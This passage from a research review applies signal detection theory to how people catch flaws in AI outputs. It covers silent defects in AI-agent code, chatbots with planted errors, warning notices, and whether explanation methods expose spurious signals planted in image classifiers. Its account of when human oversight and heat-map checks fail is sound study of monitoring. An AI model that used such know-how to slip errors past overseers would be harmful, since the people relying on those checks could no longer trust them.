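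About six of the 834 explanations that the readers accept contain a contradiction. That is 0.7%, compared with 2% of all the explanations, so the readers did filter out some of the contradictions. But eleven out of twelve of their flags are baseless, and whoever deals with the flags will probably stop taking them seriously.

Stricter readers would raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors. How strict they should be depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula. If *p* is the prevalence (the share of items that really contain a flaw), the best cut-off is the point where the height of the flawed curve divided by the height of the clean curve equals

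β = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Each cost is the difference between making that mistake and getting the same item right. The cut-off is *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′* standard deviations above the mean for clean items. When readers have a *d′* of 1.51 and prevalence is 2%, the results are as follows.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best cut-off | Contradictions caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 |
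|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 7.7 | 35 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 15.6 | 224 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 17.8 | 381 |

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, these readers should hardly ever flag anything, even though they would then miss nearly every contradiction, because they are so poor at telling contradictions from other items. The study's readers used a cut-off of 1.02, which is the best one if a miss is about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. A low hit rate on rare errors can therefore come from a sensible policy, so an experimenter who wants people to be vigilant has to tell them how bad a miss is.

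A hit rate from a test full of planted errors may also not carry over to daily use, because people who come to expect few errors have good reason to raise their cut-off. Stanislaw and Todorov report a related finding from factories, where inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their cut-off moves and not because their sensitivity drops. More training in what faults look like wouldn't help much with a change in cut-off.

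Radiologists found that they classified the same X-rays differently partly because they used different cut-offs, so they began to read all images with a low cut-off and then reread the positive ones with a high one. A second reading would also help with explanations. If a second reader with the same skill and cut-off independently checked the 166 flagged explanations, about 10 of the remaining flags would be right and 24 wrong, raising the share of correct flags from 8% to 29%. The real gain would be smaller, because a clean explanation that looked wrong to one person is likely to look wrong to the next.

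### The theory applied to people overseeing AI

Laws and guidelines increasingly require that a person oversee AI systems in high-risk settings. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight reduces risk only if the person reliably detects errors, and they propose using signal detection theory to study what helps or hinders detection. They count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones. Someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say which outputs are unfair, so two overseers with different standards will disagree about which flags are hits, however skilled they both are. The disputed verdicts in the moral scenarios raise the same difficulty.

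*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as signal detection. One of its preconditions is that the overseer can notice the relevant cues, and it lists poor interfaces, too little time and lack of training as obstacles. In the terms used here, these obstacles would mostly lower *d′*.

There is some evidence that *d′* is low in practice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they stuck to their own view 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. If wrong advice is the flaw and rejecting the advice is the flag, *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* about −0.63, so most of that 80% was reluctance to change their minds. Using their own signal detection model,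 Berger and colleagues similarly conclude that people can't distinguish right from wrong advice well enough and also use advice too little. The figures cover only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, so they leave out any errors that person and AI shared.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether the design of an AI assistant changes people's cut-offs. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, many of them misleading. One group worked alone. Three groups got a recommendation from GPT-4 (an OpenAI model), either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The researchers selected the AI's answers so that 70% were correct. Everyone did ten training puzzles with feedback and ten test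 puzzles without.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or *d′*, but they did in the criterion, *c*. Compared with people working alone, *c* was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation, by 0.21 with a recommendation and exploration tools, and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. With exploration tools only, the difference was 0.09 and not significant. For scale, if Park and colleagues' readers lowered their criterion by 0.34, their false alarm rate would rise from 15.5% to 25%, and the share of contradictions they caught would rise from 69% to 80%.

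In this experiment a hit is finding a theme, so a lower criterion means accepting a theme on less evidence, not being readier to report that the AI was wrong. The study can't show how often people caught the AI's mistakes. The results fit Benk and Miller's conclusion that people became less demanding when an AI told them what to think, but their claim that experts are just as susceptible has weaker support. Knowing more about such puzzles predicted a higher *d′* and had no effect on *c*, but this doesn't test whether a recommendation moved knowledgeable people's cut-offs as far as other people's. All the participants were laypeople, and ten test puzzles each is very few for estimating anyone's *d′*, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in skill between the groups.

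### Where the theory fits badly

The theory assumes one impression and one decision per item, which suits a short chain with at most one planted flaw much better than a long explanation with several. Suppose a chain leaves out three steps, and a reader has a 39% chance of noticing each gap, independently of the others. The reader has a 77% chance of noticing at least one, and so looks very good at flagging the chain. But on average the reader finds only 1.2 of the three gaps. Someone who fixes one gap and approves the rest of the chain leaves the other two in place.

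Counting the flaws found, as Schroter and colleagues did with their *BMJ* reviewers, leaves no proper false-alarm rate, because a paper with nine planted errors has no definite number of places where a reviewer could have complained wrongly. One solution is to split the text into claims and score each one, as Son and Bolton (2025) do for explanations of product recommendations in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*. "This film has an actor you like" makes one claim about the film and another about the user, and each can be a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. There was no established method for combining the two results, so they devised their own rules. They score the system that writes the explanations, but the same method would work for a reader who marks every step. Claims in an argument are also not independent, since a false premise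 in step two makes step four look wrong as well.

Readers may also stop early. Someone who finds a wrong sum in step two has a reason to reject the whole explanation and stop reading, so missing an error in step five may not reflect their ability to spot it. Radiologists call a version of this satisfaction of search, in which a doctor who has found one abnormality is more likely to overlook another. Bored or hurried readers also stop early, even when they have found nothing, and their scores then look like poor sensitivity. An experimenter can reduce the problem by planting only one flaw in each explanation, varying its position and asking people to carry on after their first flag. Showing the explanation one sentence at a time and recording reading times, as Zabrucky and Ratner did with children's stories, would show whether a reader who missed a flaw had reached it.

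## Do people find flaws when nobody has told them to look?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from people who knew they were looking for errors. Someone reading an AI's answer at work usually hasn't been told to look for them. The few experiments closer to that situation have found low rates. In one, programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects in an AI's code, and in another, learners reported about 15% of a chatbot's errors. The materials differ too much to compare these rates directly with the 69% of Park and colleagues' readers who caught a contradiction. But experimenters also differ in how much they tell people beforehand, which probably affects the results.

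### Degrees of warning

An experimenter can tell participants nothing about errors, tell them exactly what to look for, or do something in between. Here are possible instructions for the invented chain of reasoning about a car in a disabled-parking bay.

| Degree of warning | What the reader might hear |
|---|---|
| Nothing said | "Read the system's verdict and say how far you agree." |
| General notice | "The system can make mistakes." |
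| Question | "Does the reasoning contain an error?" |
| Statement that there is a flaw | "One of these five steps is wrong. Which one?" |
| Statement of its kind | "One of these steps contradicts an earlier one. Which one?" |

Detection is spontaneous when nobody has asked or warned the reader to look for a flaw, so only the first row measures spontaneous detection. Detection after a notice or a statement is forewarned. A question makes the reader consider that there may be a flaw, without confirming that there is one.

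The studies described earlier fall at different points on this scale. Danry and colleagues said nothing about deception until the end of their experiment. Markman warned some of the children, and Winograd and Johnston asked each child questions that moved down the scale. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* asks people to locate the error, which implies that there is one. Adebayo and colleagues' user study of planted signals had one group that was warned and one that was not.

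Park and colleagues asked whether the reasoning contained an error, which puts them in the third row. They nevertheless describe this question as capturing "spontaneous, low-friction scrutiny", in conditions like ordinary use, where people often skim. The question doesn't force anyone to check line by line, but someone who skimmed the parking chain and would have moved on now has to decide whether something was wrong with it. This will lead some people to notice a contradiction they would otherwise have missed, and may lead others to see an error that isn't there. Every group in the study was asked the question, so nobody knows how large these effects are. For people who skim, the published hit rates are best taken as upper limits on spontaneous detection.

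It is hard to measure whether people notice flaws unprompted, because asking about errors prompts people to look for them. An experimenter can ask each person once without warning, but after that the person will expect the question. The alternative is to record something people do differently if they have noticed the flaw, such as correcting it.

### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, took this approach with programming. They gave 36 people with at least a basic knowledge of Python six short tasks each. In every task, an AI coding agent (a program that writes and edits code on request) put a solution straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run a set of checks, which the code had to pass before they could hand it in. The instructions said that the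 checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement or handled every unusual case correctly. This amounts to a general notice, although it was about the checks, not the agent.

The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another (it was wrong but passed the checks) and visibly failed the checks in the third, where a comment beside them explained the problem. The researchers varied the order between participants.

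One task was to calculate what each club member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. In the version with a silent defect, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants resolved 10 of the 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%). The researchers then showed them the results for their first three solutions, and in the second round they resolved 18 of 35 (51.4%). Most had just learned that they had handed in faulty code, so the second round was closer to a test of forewarned detection than the first. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Some of the gain could also have come from practice, because no group did the second round without seeing its results.

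Participants usually missed defects because of how they checked, not because they didn't check at all. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, they did something beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 tasks they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 40 they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants misread that evidence in five cases, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They resolved the defect in the other 26 cases and in two more tasks by other routes, for a total of 28.

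Markman similarly explained why children miss contradictions by describing a series of steps, any of which can fail. The programming study has the advantage of showing at which step people stopped. Participants did extra checking in about the same share of tasks in both rounds (92% and 91%), but they got better at using what they found. When they had produced evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

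Participants' confidence gave little indication of whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results barely changed their average confidence on silent-defect tasks, which went from 4.17 to 4.09. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that they would have found the missed defects by looking for five more minutes.

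The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants resolved the billing defect in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Skill appears to matter too. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The exercises were short and took place in a laboratory, and one participant said they felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. People may check more carefully when the code matters, or less carefully when there is far more of it.

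### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task right after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1%). Seeing an AI fail may make people careful for one task, and a single success may undo the effect, but these results alone don't establish that.

The evidence for this is weak, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. The two groups had 12 and six participants, most of whom contributed two tasks each. The difference was only just significant (p = .046), and one more success in the smaller group would have made a comparison of the task counts non-significant. The figures are also slightly inconsistent: the two groups add up to 13 resolved defects out of 35, but the paper's overall rate for silent defects that followed a visible failure is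 40%, which would be 14.

Another difficulty is that participants resolved 38.9% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. If the failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. The rate straight after a failure was only 11 points above the 38.9% baseline, so most of the contrast comes from the very low score of six people. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but a larger experiment that varies the timing is needed before anyone designs a warning system around this effect.

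### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic. The 177 participants, including college students and other adults, worked through practice problems on a site like an online course provider's and consulted the chatbot when they wanted.

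The researchers gave participants a good deal of encouragement to find the errors. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News article from the university where Li works, reports that they told participants to report any issue they noticed, using a button under every response, and offered a small bonus for doing so. Participants also had an online textbook and could use search engines. The instruction resembles Park and colleagues' question, but it applied throughout, and participants didn't have to give an answer for each response.

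On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Some learners may have noticed an error without pressing the button, but given the low scores, most evidently didn't correct it themselves. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors reduced learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they could do the task. The study was quasi-experimental, without all the controls of a fully randomised trial, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap in scores. Those differences would have to be very large to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

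Many learners checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This works well for experts, but beginners have few beliefs about statistics that a wrong answer could contradict, and some of those beliefs may be wrong. Other learners assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often, but as with Park and colleagues' readers, the causation could run either way.

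People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors, but practice scores dropped most among women and among people who knew less about statistics beforehand. Counting reported errors therefore isn't a reliable way to tell who is harmed most by them. In Stevens News, Li suggested that a course might introduce such a chatbot only after students have learned the basics.

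### What a general notice does

Many AI products display a line saying that the system can make mistakes, but the evidence that this changes what people do is poor. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI to complete a task and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, by Kıyak and colleagues, a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

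More specific information seems to help more. People got better at checking a system's errors in three kinds of task when Cabrera and colleagues described where it tended to fail. Those descriptions are close to the last row of the table, where the experimenter names the kind of flaw, though they don't tell people whether the answer in front of them has one.

A notice can change behaviour without making people better at finding errors. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested one with 252 seventh-grade pupils, aged 12 and 13, at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised systems of linear equations with software in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Some saw a message three times saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should read his messages thoughtfully and think critically about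 them. The others saw a message asking them only to read his messages carefully.

The warned pupils asked for more hints, averaging 1.09 per problem step against 0.75 for the others (p = .02). Their error rate and time per step didn't differ significantly. It is slightly odd that pupils with reason to doubt the tutor asked it for more help. Perhaps they wanted to check one hint against the next, or perhaps the warning made them less sure of themselves. Only one of the two messages told pupils to think critically, so the effect may not come from the warning about errors at all.

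The study couldn't measure whether warned pupils were better at detecting errors, because Maddox didn't make any. The researchers wrote all the hints in advance so that both versions would behave identically. The study also didn't show whether the warning helped pupils learn, because many of them missed the final test when classes were cancelled, and the researchers didn't report test scores.

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built the warning into the chatbot's own answers. A version that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but had mixed effects on learning. One likely reason is that constant uncertainty doesn't show learners which answers to doubt, and the researchers conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors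 in logic, but didn't lead them to consult other resources more.

### Better detection or more suspicion?

If a warning leads people to reject more wrong answers, they may have become better at telling wrong answers from right ones (sensitivity, *d′*) or only more willing to reject any answer (criterion, *c*). Separating the two requires showing both flawed and clean items to a warned group and an unwarned group.

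Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) come closest to this in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, write three answers to each general-knowledge question: one correct, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. Where a correct answer had "white", for example, the subtle version had "pale violet hue" and the obvious one "a brilliant shade of neon green". Each of 419 participants read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. About half saw a warning on every answer that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

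The warning tag lowered ratings of both kinds of fabrication but had no significant effect on ratings of correct answers. Nahar and colleagues conclude that the warning helped people detect fabrications without damaging their trust in genuine content. The effect was small, and the type of answer explained far more of the variation in ratings than the warning did. The warning also made people click "dislike" more often but had no significant effect on "like" or "share", so it did little to stop false answers from spreading.

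Readers could also show this pattern if the notice only made them more suspicious. Suppose readers with a *d′* of 1.5 flag half of the flawed answers and about 7% of the clean ones. If a notice only makes them a little readier to complain, they might flag 62% of the flawed answers and 12% of the clean ones. The increase is more than twice as large for flawed answers, although the readers are no better at telling the two apart. A significance test could also easily miss the five-point increase for clean answers. Comparing average ratings can't rule out a pure increase in suspicion, but a researcher could check for one by using the ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected to draw an ROC curve for each group.

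Their unwarned group also had some warning. The researchers knew that questions about accuracy affect how people behave, so they had participants choose whether to like or share each answer before rating its accuracy. But from the second answer on, everyone knew that a question about accuracy was coming. The experiment therefore shows how a notice affects people who already expect to be asked about accuracy, not people who have had no prompt.

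The other studies each lack something that the comparison needs.

| Study | Strongest warning | Flawed items? | Clean items? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Question | Yes | Yes | A group that didn't get the question |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Notice about the checks, then results | Yes | Yes | How often people wrongly changed correct code |
| Nagashima and colleagues | Notice | No | Yes | Any errors to detect |
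| Nahar and colleagues | Notice and rating of accuracy | Yes | Yes | A group with no question about accuracy, and separate scores for sensitivity and criterion |

The gap in the programming study is unfortunate because one task in three had correct code. Participants who became suspicious after the first round may have "fixed" things that weren't broken, in which case suspicion would explain part of the improvement. But they also got better at interpreting revealing evidence, which suggests that suspicion doesn't explain all of it. The table in Blanchard and colleagues' review lists sensitivity and response bias as outcomes for only one of the 18 studies, and that study varied how polite a chatbot was, not whether it came with a warning.

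### When flaws are rare

Some of these experiments, like Park and colleagues' study, probably contained many more flaws than people meet in ordinary use. For example, two-thirds of the answers in Nahar and colleagues' study contained a fabrication. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people looking for a target among other objects miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. This matters for jobs like breast-cancer screening, because only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

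*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't change reliably. Small studies tended to find larger increases in the evidence demanded, so the true increase may be somewhat smaller than the average. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, didn't differ reliably from novices.

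The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes shift the other way and start to count milder cases as targets. If the same holds for AI, a programmer whose agent's code keeps working should become steadily less ready to report a problem, while someone reading moral or medical advice, who seldom finds out whether it was right, might not. This is speculation, because none of the experiments described above compared an AI that seldom errs with one that errs often. Reading explanations also differs from searching images, because searchers know what a weapon or a tumour looks like, while a missing premise has no particular appearance.

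People may also stop looking. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little and so missing its failures. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when they don't explain their behaviour. In one experiment the paper describes, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their programming study, a regular user of AI said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

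Scores make it hard to tell a cautious reader, who considers a doubtful step but lets it pass, from a complacent one, who never considers it. Suppose a reader with a *d′* of 1.5 and a neutral criterion stops paying attention to 30% of explanations and accepts those by default. The hit rate falls from 77% to 54% and the false-alarm rate from 23% to 16%, so measured *d′* drops to 1.1 and the criterion rises to 0.45. A notice that gets this reader to pay attention again would raise both the hit rate and *d′*, while the same notice might only make an attentive reader more suspicious.

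Researchers have not settled how much inattention contributes to people missing rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If that were the whole explanation, sensitivity should also have fallen in the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, and on average it didn't.

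Attempts to reduce the effect have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that helped people detect more rare targets was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, before returning to the usual rare targets without feedback. This method also increased false alarms. Inserting bursts of planted errors into someone's everyday work with an AI might similarly keep them reporting problems, but on this evidence they would also reject more correct answers.

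## How is a bug planted in a model, and do explanation methods register it?

People can use an explanation to find a planted bug only if the explanation method registers it, so researchers have also tested the methods without human judges. The best-known tests date from 2020 to 2022, and most used image classifiers. In these tests, the methods responded when a model relied on a conspicuous mark and the tester already knew where to look. But they responded almost as strongly to the same mark in models that ignored it, and they mostly failed to register a less visible bug.

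### Three kinds of explanation

Most of the feature attribution methods in these tests start from the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for a class would change if one pixel changed slightly. Pixels with a large gradient show up brightly on the heat map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the picture, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the picture fades in from black. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network from the output and discards negative signals.

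Concept activation measures how much a class score depends on an idea that the tester supplies, such as "hospital tag". The tester collects pictures that show the tag and trains a simple classifier to separate them from other pictures using the model's internal activity. The classifier gives a direction in that activity that represents the tag. If moving in that direction raises a class's score, the score depends on the tag. The method can only test ideas that somebody has thought of.

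Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced the model's output for a particular input. An example ranks high if training without it would noticeably change the model's error on that input. Retraining the model once per example would take too long, so researchers estimate the effect mathematically.

### Bugs in the data, the model and the input

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted bugs by where they enter the machine learning pipeline. They planted four bugs and examined how these affected the heat maps from about 15 attribution methods. They compared the heat maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look in brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1, and two random images score close to 0.

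| Where the bug enters | What the researchers did | What happened to the heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most highlighted the background |
| Training data | Swapped the labels of 10% of the pictures | A mislabelled picture got almost the same map as when its label was right (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Model | Reset a trained network's weights to random values, starting from the top layer | Several methods, including guided backpropagation, gave much the same map as before |
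| Input at test time | Gave pictures of clothing to a model trained on handwritten digits | Many looked similar to the maps of a model trained on clothing |

The model clearly learned the background bug, because it was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them. The evidence that the maps revealed the bug is a little weaker than the paper suggests. When the maps were compared with a target that put all the weight on the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.1. All of them scored at least 0.78 against a second target. However, the researchers had weighted that target by each method's own map of the empty background, so they were partly comparing each method with itself.

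The clothing test also shows that structural similarity can miss differences in which pixels two maps rank as most important. Gradient maps from the digit model and the clothing model had a structural similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was about zero.

### Planting a tag, stripes or a blur

In the background experiment, the researchers knew what the bug was. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would help someone who didn't know what it was. Their procedure has four steps.

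1. Choose a signal and a class. The signals were the hospital tag "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the bone-age task, the class was children who had not reached puberty.
2. Add the signal to the training pictures of that class and no others.
3. Train a new model on the altered pictures.
4. Check that the model really relies on the signal.

The researchers did this for hand X-rays in five age categories, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They trained five models for each condition from different random starting points and averaged the results.

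For the fourth step they defined a spurious score. If *f*(*x*) is the class that the model gives to picture *x*, *x* + *s* is the same picture with the signal added, and *j* is the class that had the signal in training, then

spurious score = P[ *f*(*x* + *s*) = *j*, given that *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ]

Suppose a model puts 150 untagged X-rays in classes other than pre-puberty. The tester adds the tag to all 150, and the model now classifies 135 of them as pre-puberty, for a score of 135/150, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. Models in between counted as neither, so the results concern models that depend very heavily on the signal. A real classifier that relies on a tag only when the bones are hard to read would probably be harder to catch.

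### What the three measures say to someone with one model

Each measure compares two heat maps by structural similarity. For known-signal detection, the researchers compared the faulty model's map of a tagged X-ray with an ideal map that puts all the weight on the tag, so a high score is good. For cause for concern, they compared the faulty and clean models' maps of an ordinary X-ray, and a high score is bad because the faulty model's map would raise no suspicion. For false alarm, they compared the two models' maps of a tagged X-ray and, in a variant, the clean model's map with the ideal one. High scores are bad in both comparisons because they mean that the clean model appears to use the tag when it actually ignores it.

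The bone-age results were:

| Measure | Gradient, tag | SmoothGrad, tag | Integrated gradients, tag | Guided backpropagation, tag | All four, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| False alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | Not given |

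Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

An engineer with one bone-age classifier, no clean copy, and no idea that it relies on the tag couldn't calculate any of these numbers, since each requires either a clean model or the location of the planted signal. But the known-signal scores of 0.65 to 0.81 suggest that the tag would probably be highlighted if she happened to pick a tagged X-ray and asked for the map for the pre-puberty class.

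A highlighted tag is weak evidence that the classifier uses it, because the tag would be highlighted nearly as much if the classifier ignored it. With gradient maps, the faulty model's map had a similarity of 0.65 to the ideal map, and the clean model's had 0.56. For the dog breeds, the clean model's gradient maps were closer to the ideal map than the faulty model's (0.76 against 0.71).

If she looked only at ordinary X-rays, the maps would have no tag to highlight. She would have to notice something odd in a map of a hand without knowing what a clean classifier's map looks like. This is one likely reason why people in both of Adebayo and colleagues' studies had trouble rejecting models with a spurious signal.

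Guided backpropagation has the best known-signal score but the worst score on every other measure. A finding from the 2020 study may explain why: the method's maps barely changed when the researchers reset the upper layers of the network. A method that produces similar maps whatever the model has learned will highlight a conspicuous tag in any model.

The failure on the blur is worse, because known-signal scores of 0.13 to 0.21 mean that even an engineer who suspected the blur couldn't have confirmed it from a heat map. This may be because a heat map shows where something is, and a blur affects a whole region, so no particular pixel is responsible for it. In the 2020 study, the background did show up in the heat maps, but sky and bamboo are much easier to see than a blur.

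The other two kinds of explanation also depended on the researchers already suspecting the bug. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it missed the blur. It gave no false alarms for clean models. When the researchers supplied only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist, a statistical test found no significant difference between the faulty models and the clean ones, though this doesn't show that there was none.

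Training-point ranking placed more tagged training pictures near the top for the faulty model, as long as the input was a tagged X-ray. But a common check on such rankings is the share of top-ranked examples from the same class as the input. This share was higher for faulty models than for clean ones, so an engineer relying on it would trust the faulty model more.

Someone who already suspects the tag can test for it without any of these methods, by pasting it onto some X-rays and counting how many answers change. This is how the researchers established that the model was faulty. Explanations would be most useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to suspect, but they did worst in that case.

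### If the maps differ, can anyone use the difference?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no sign of an unknown signal, but on the study's own scale, a cause-for-concern score of 0.37 is weak similarity. Three of the four methods therefore gave noticeably different maps of ordinary X-rays depending on whether the model had learned the tag. The conclusion may well be right for a person with one model and nothing to compare it with, but the scores don't establish it.

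The scores also lack a baseline. Two clean models trained from different random starting points will give somewhat different maps. If those maps also have a similarity of about 0.37, the difference between the faulty and clean models could come from random variation in training and isn't evidence that the tag had an effect. A typical similarity of 0.8 between clean models would be clear evidence that the tag changed the maps. The researchers had five models per condition, enough to compare clean models with each other, but they don't report this comparison.

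Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, looked for such a trace with a classifier in place of a human viewer. They trained 100 models with a planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture) and 100 without. They then trained the classifier on 70 models of each kind to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty or a clean model, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means the explanation carries no usable information. The pictures were simple computer-generated shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes.

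| Explanation | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unaltered pictures of other classes | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, unaltered pictures of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

The columns for unaltered pictures of other classes matter most, because these pictures contain neither the planted signal nor the kind of object it was paired with. All three kinds of explanation still did better than chance on them. On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a faulty model almost every time from a heat map that, according to the researchers, looks normal to a human observer.

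These percentages are also for single explanations, but an engineer can look at many. If each map gave the right answer 69% of the time and the maps were independent, a majority vote over 25 of them would be right about 98% of the time. Maps from one model share its quirks, so the real gain would be smaller.

On the same 3dshapes pictures, cause-for-concern scores for the heat maps were between 0.81 and 0.85, which is high similarity on the earlier scale and should have meant that nobody could tell the models apart. The scale also doesn't seem to transfer between experiments. Cardozo and colleagues found that pure noise used as a heat map scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, against 1 for an ideal map, whereas Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images. The two teams may have generated or scaled their noise differently. A similarity score alone doesn't show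 whether a bug is detectable.

The reply doesn't solve the engineer's problem, though. To train the second classifier, somebody has to build 100 models with the bug and 100 without, which requires knowing what the bug is. Cardozo and colleagues call the signal unknown because nobody tells the classifier about it, but they trained and tested each classifier on models with the same signal. Training on models with squares and stripes and testing on models with noise would be closer to the engineer's situation. Their results show that the explanations contained information about the bug, but not whether anyone could extract it without first knowing what to look for.

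### Shortcuts in text

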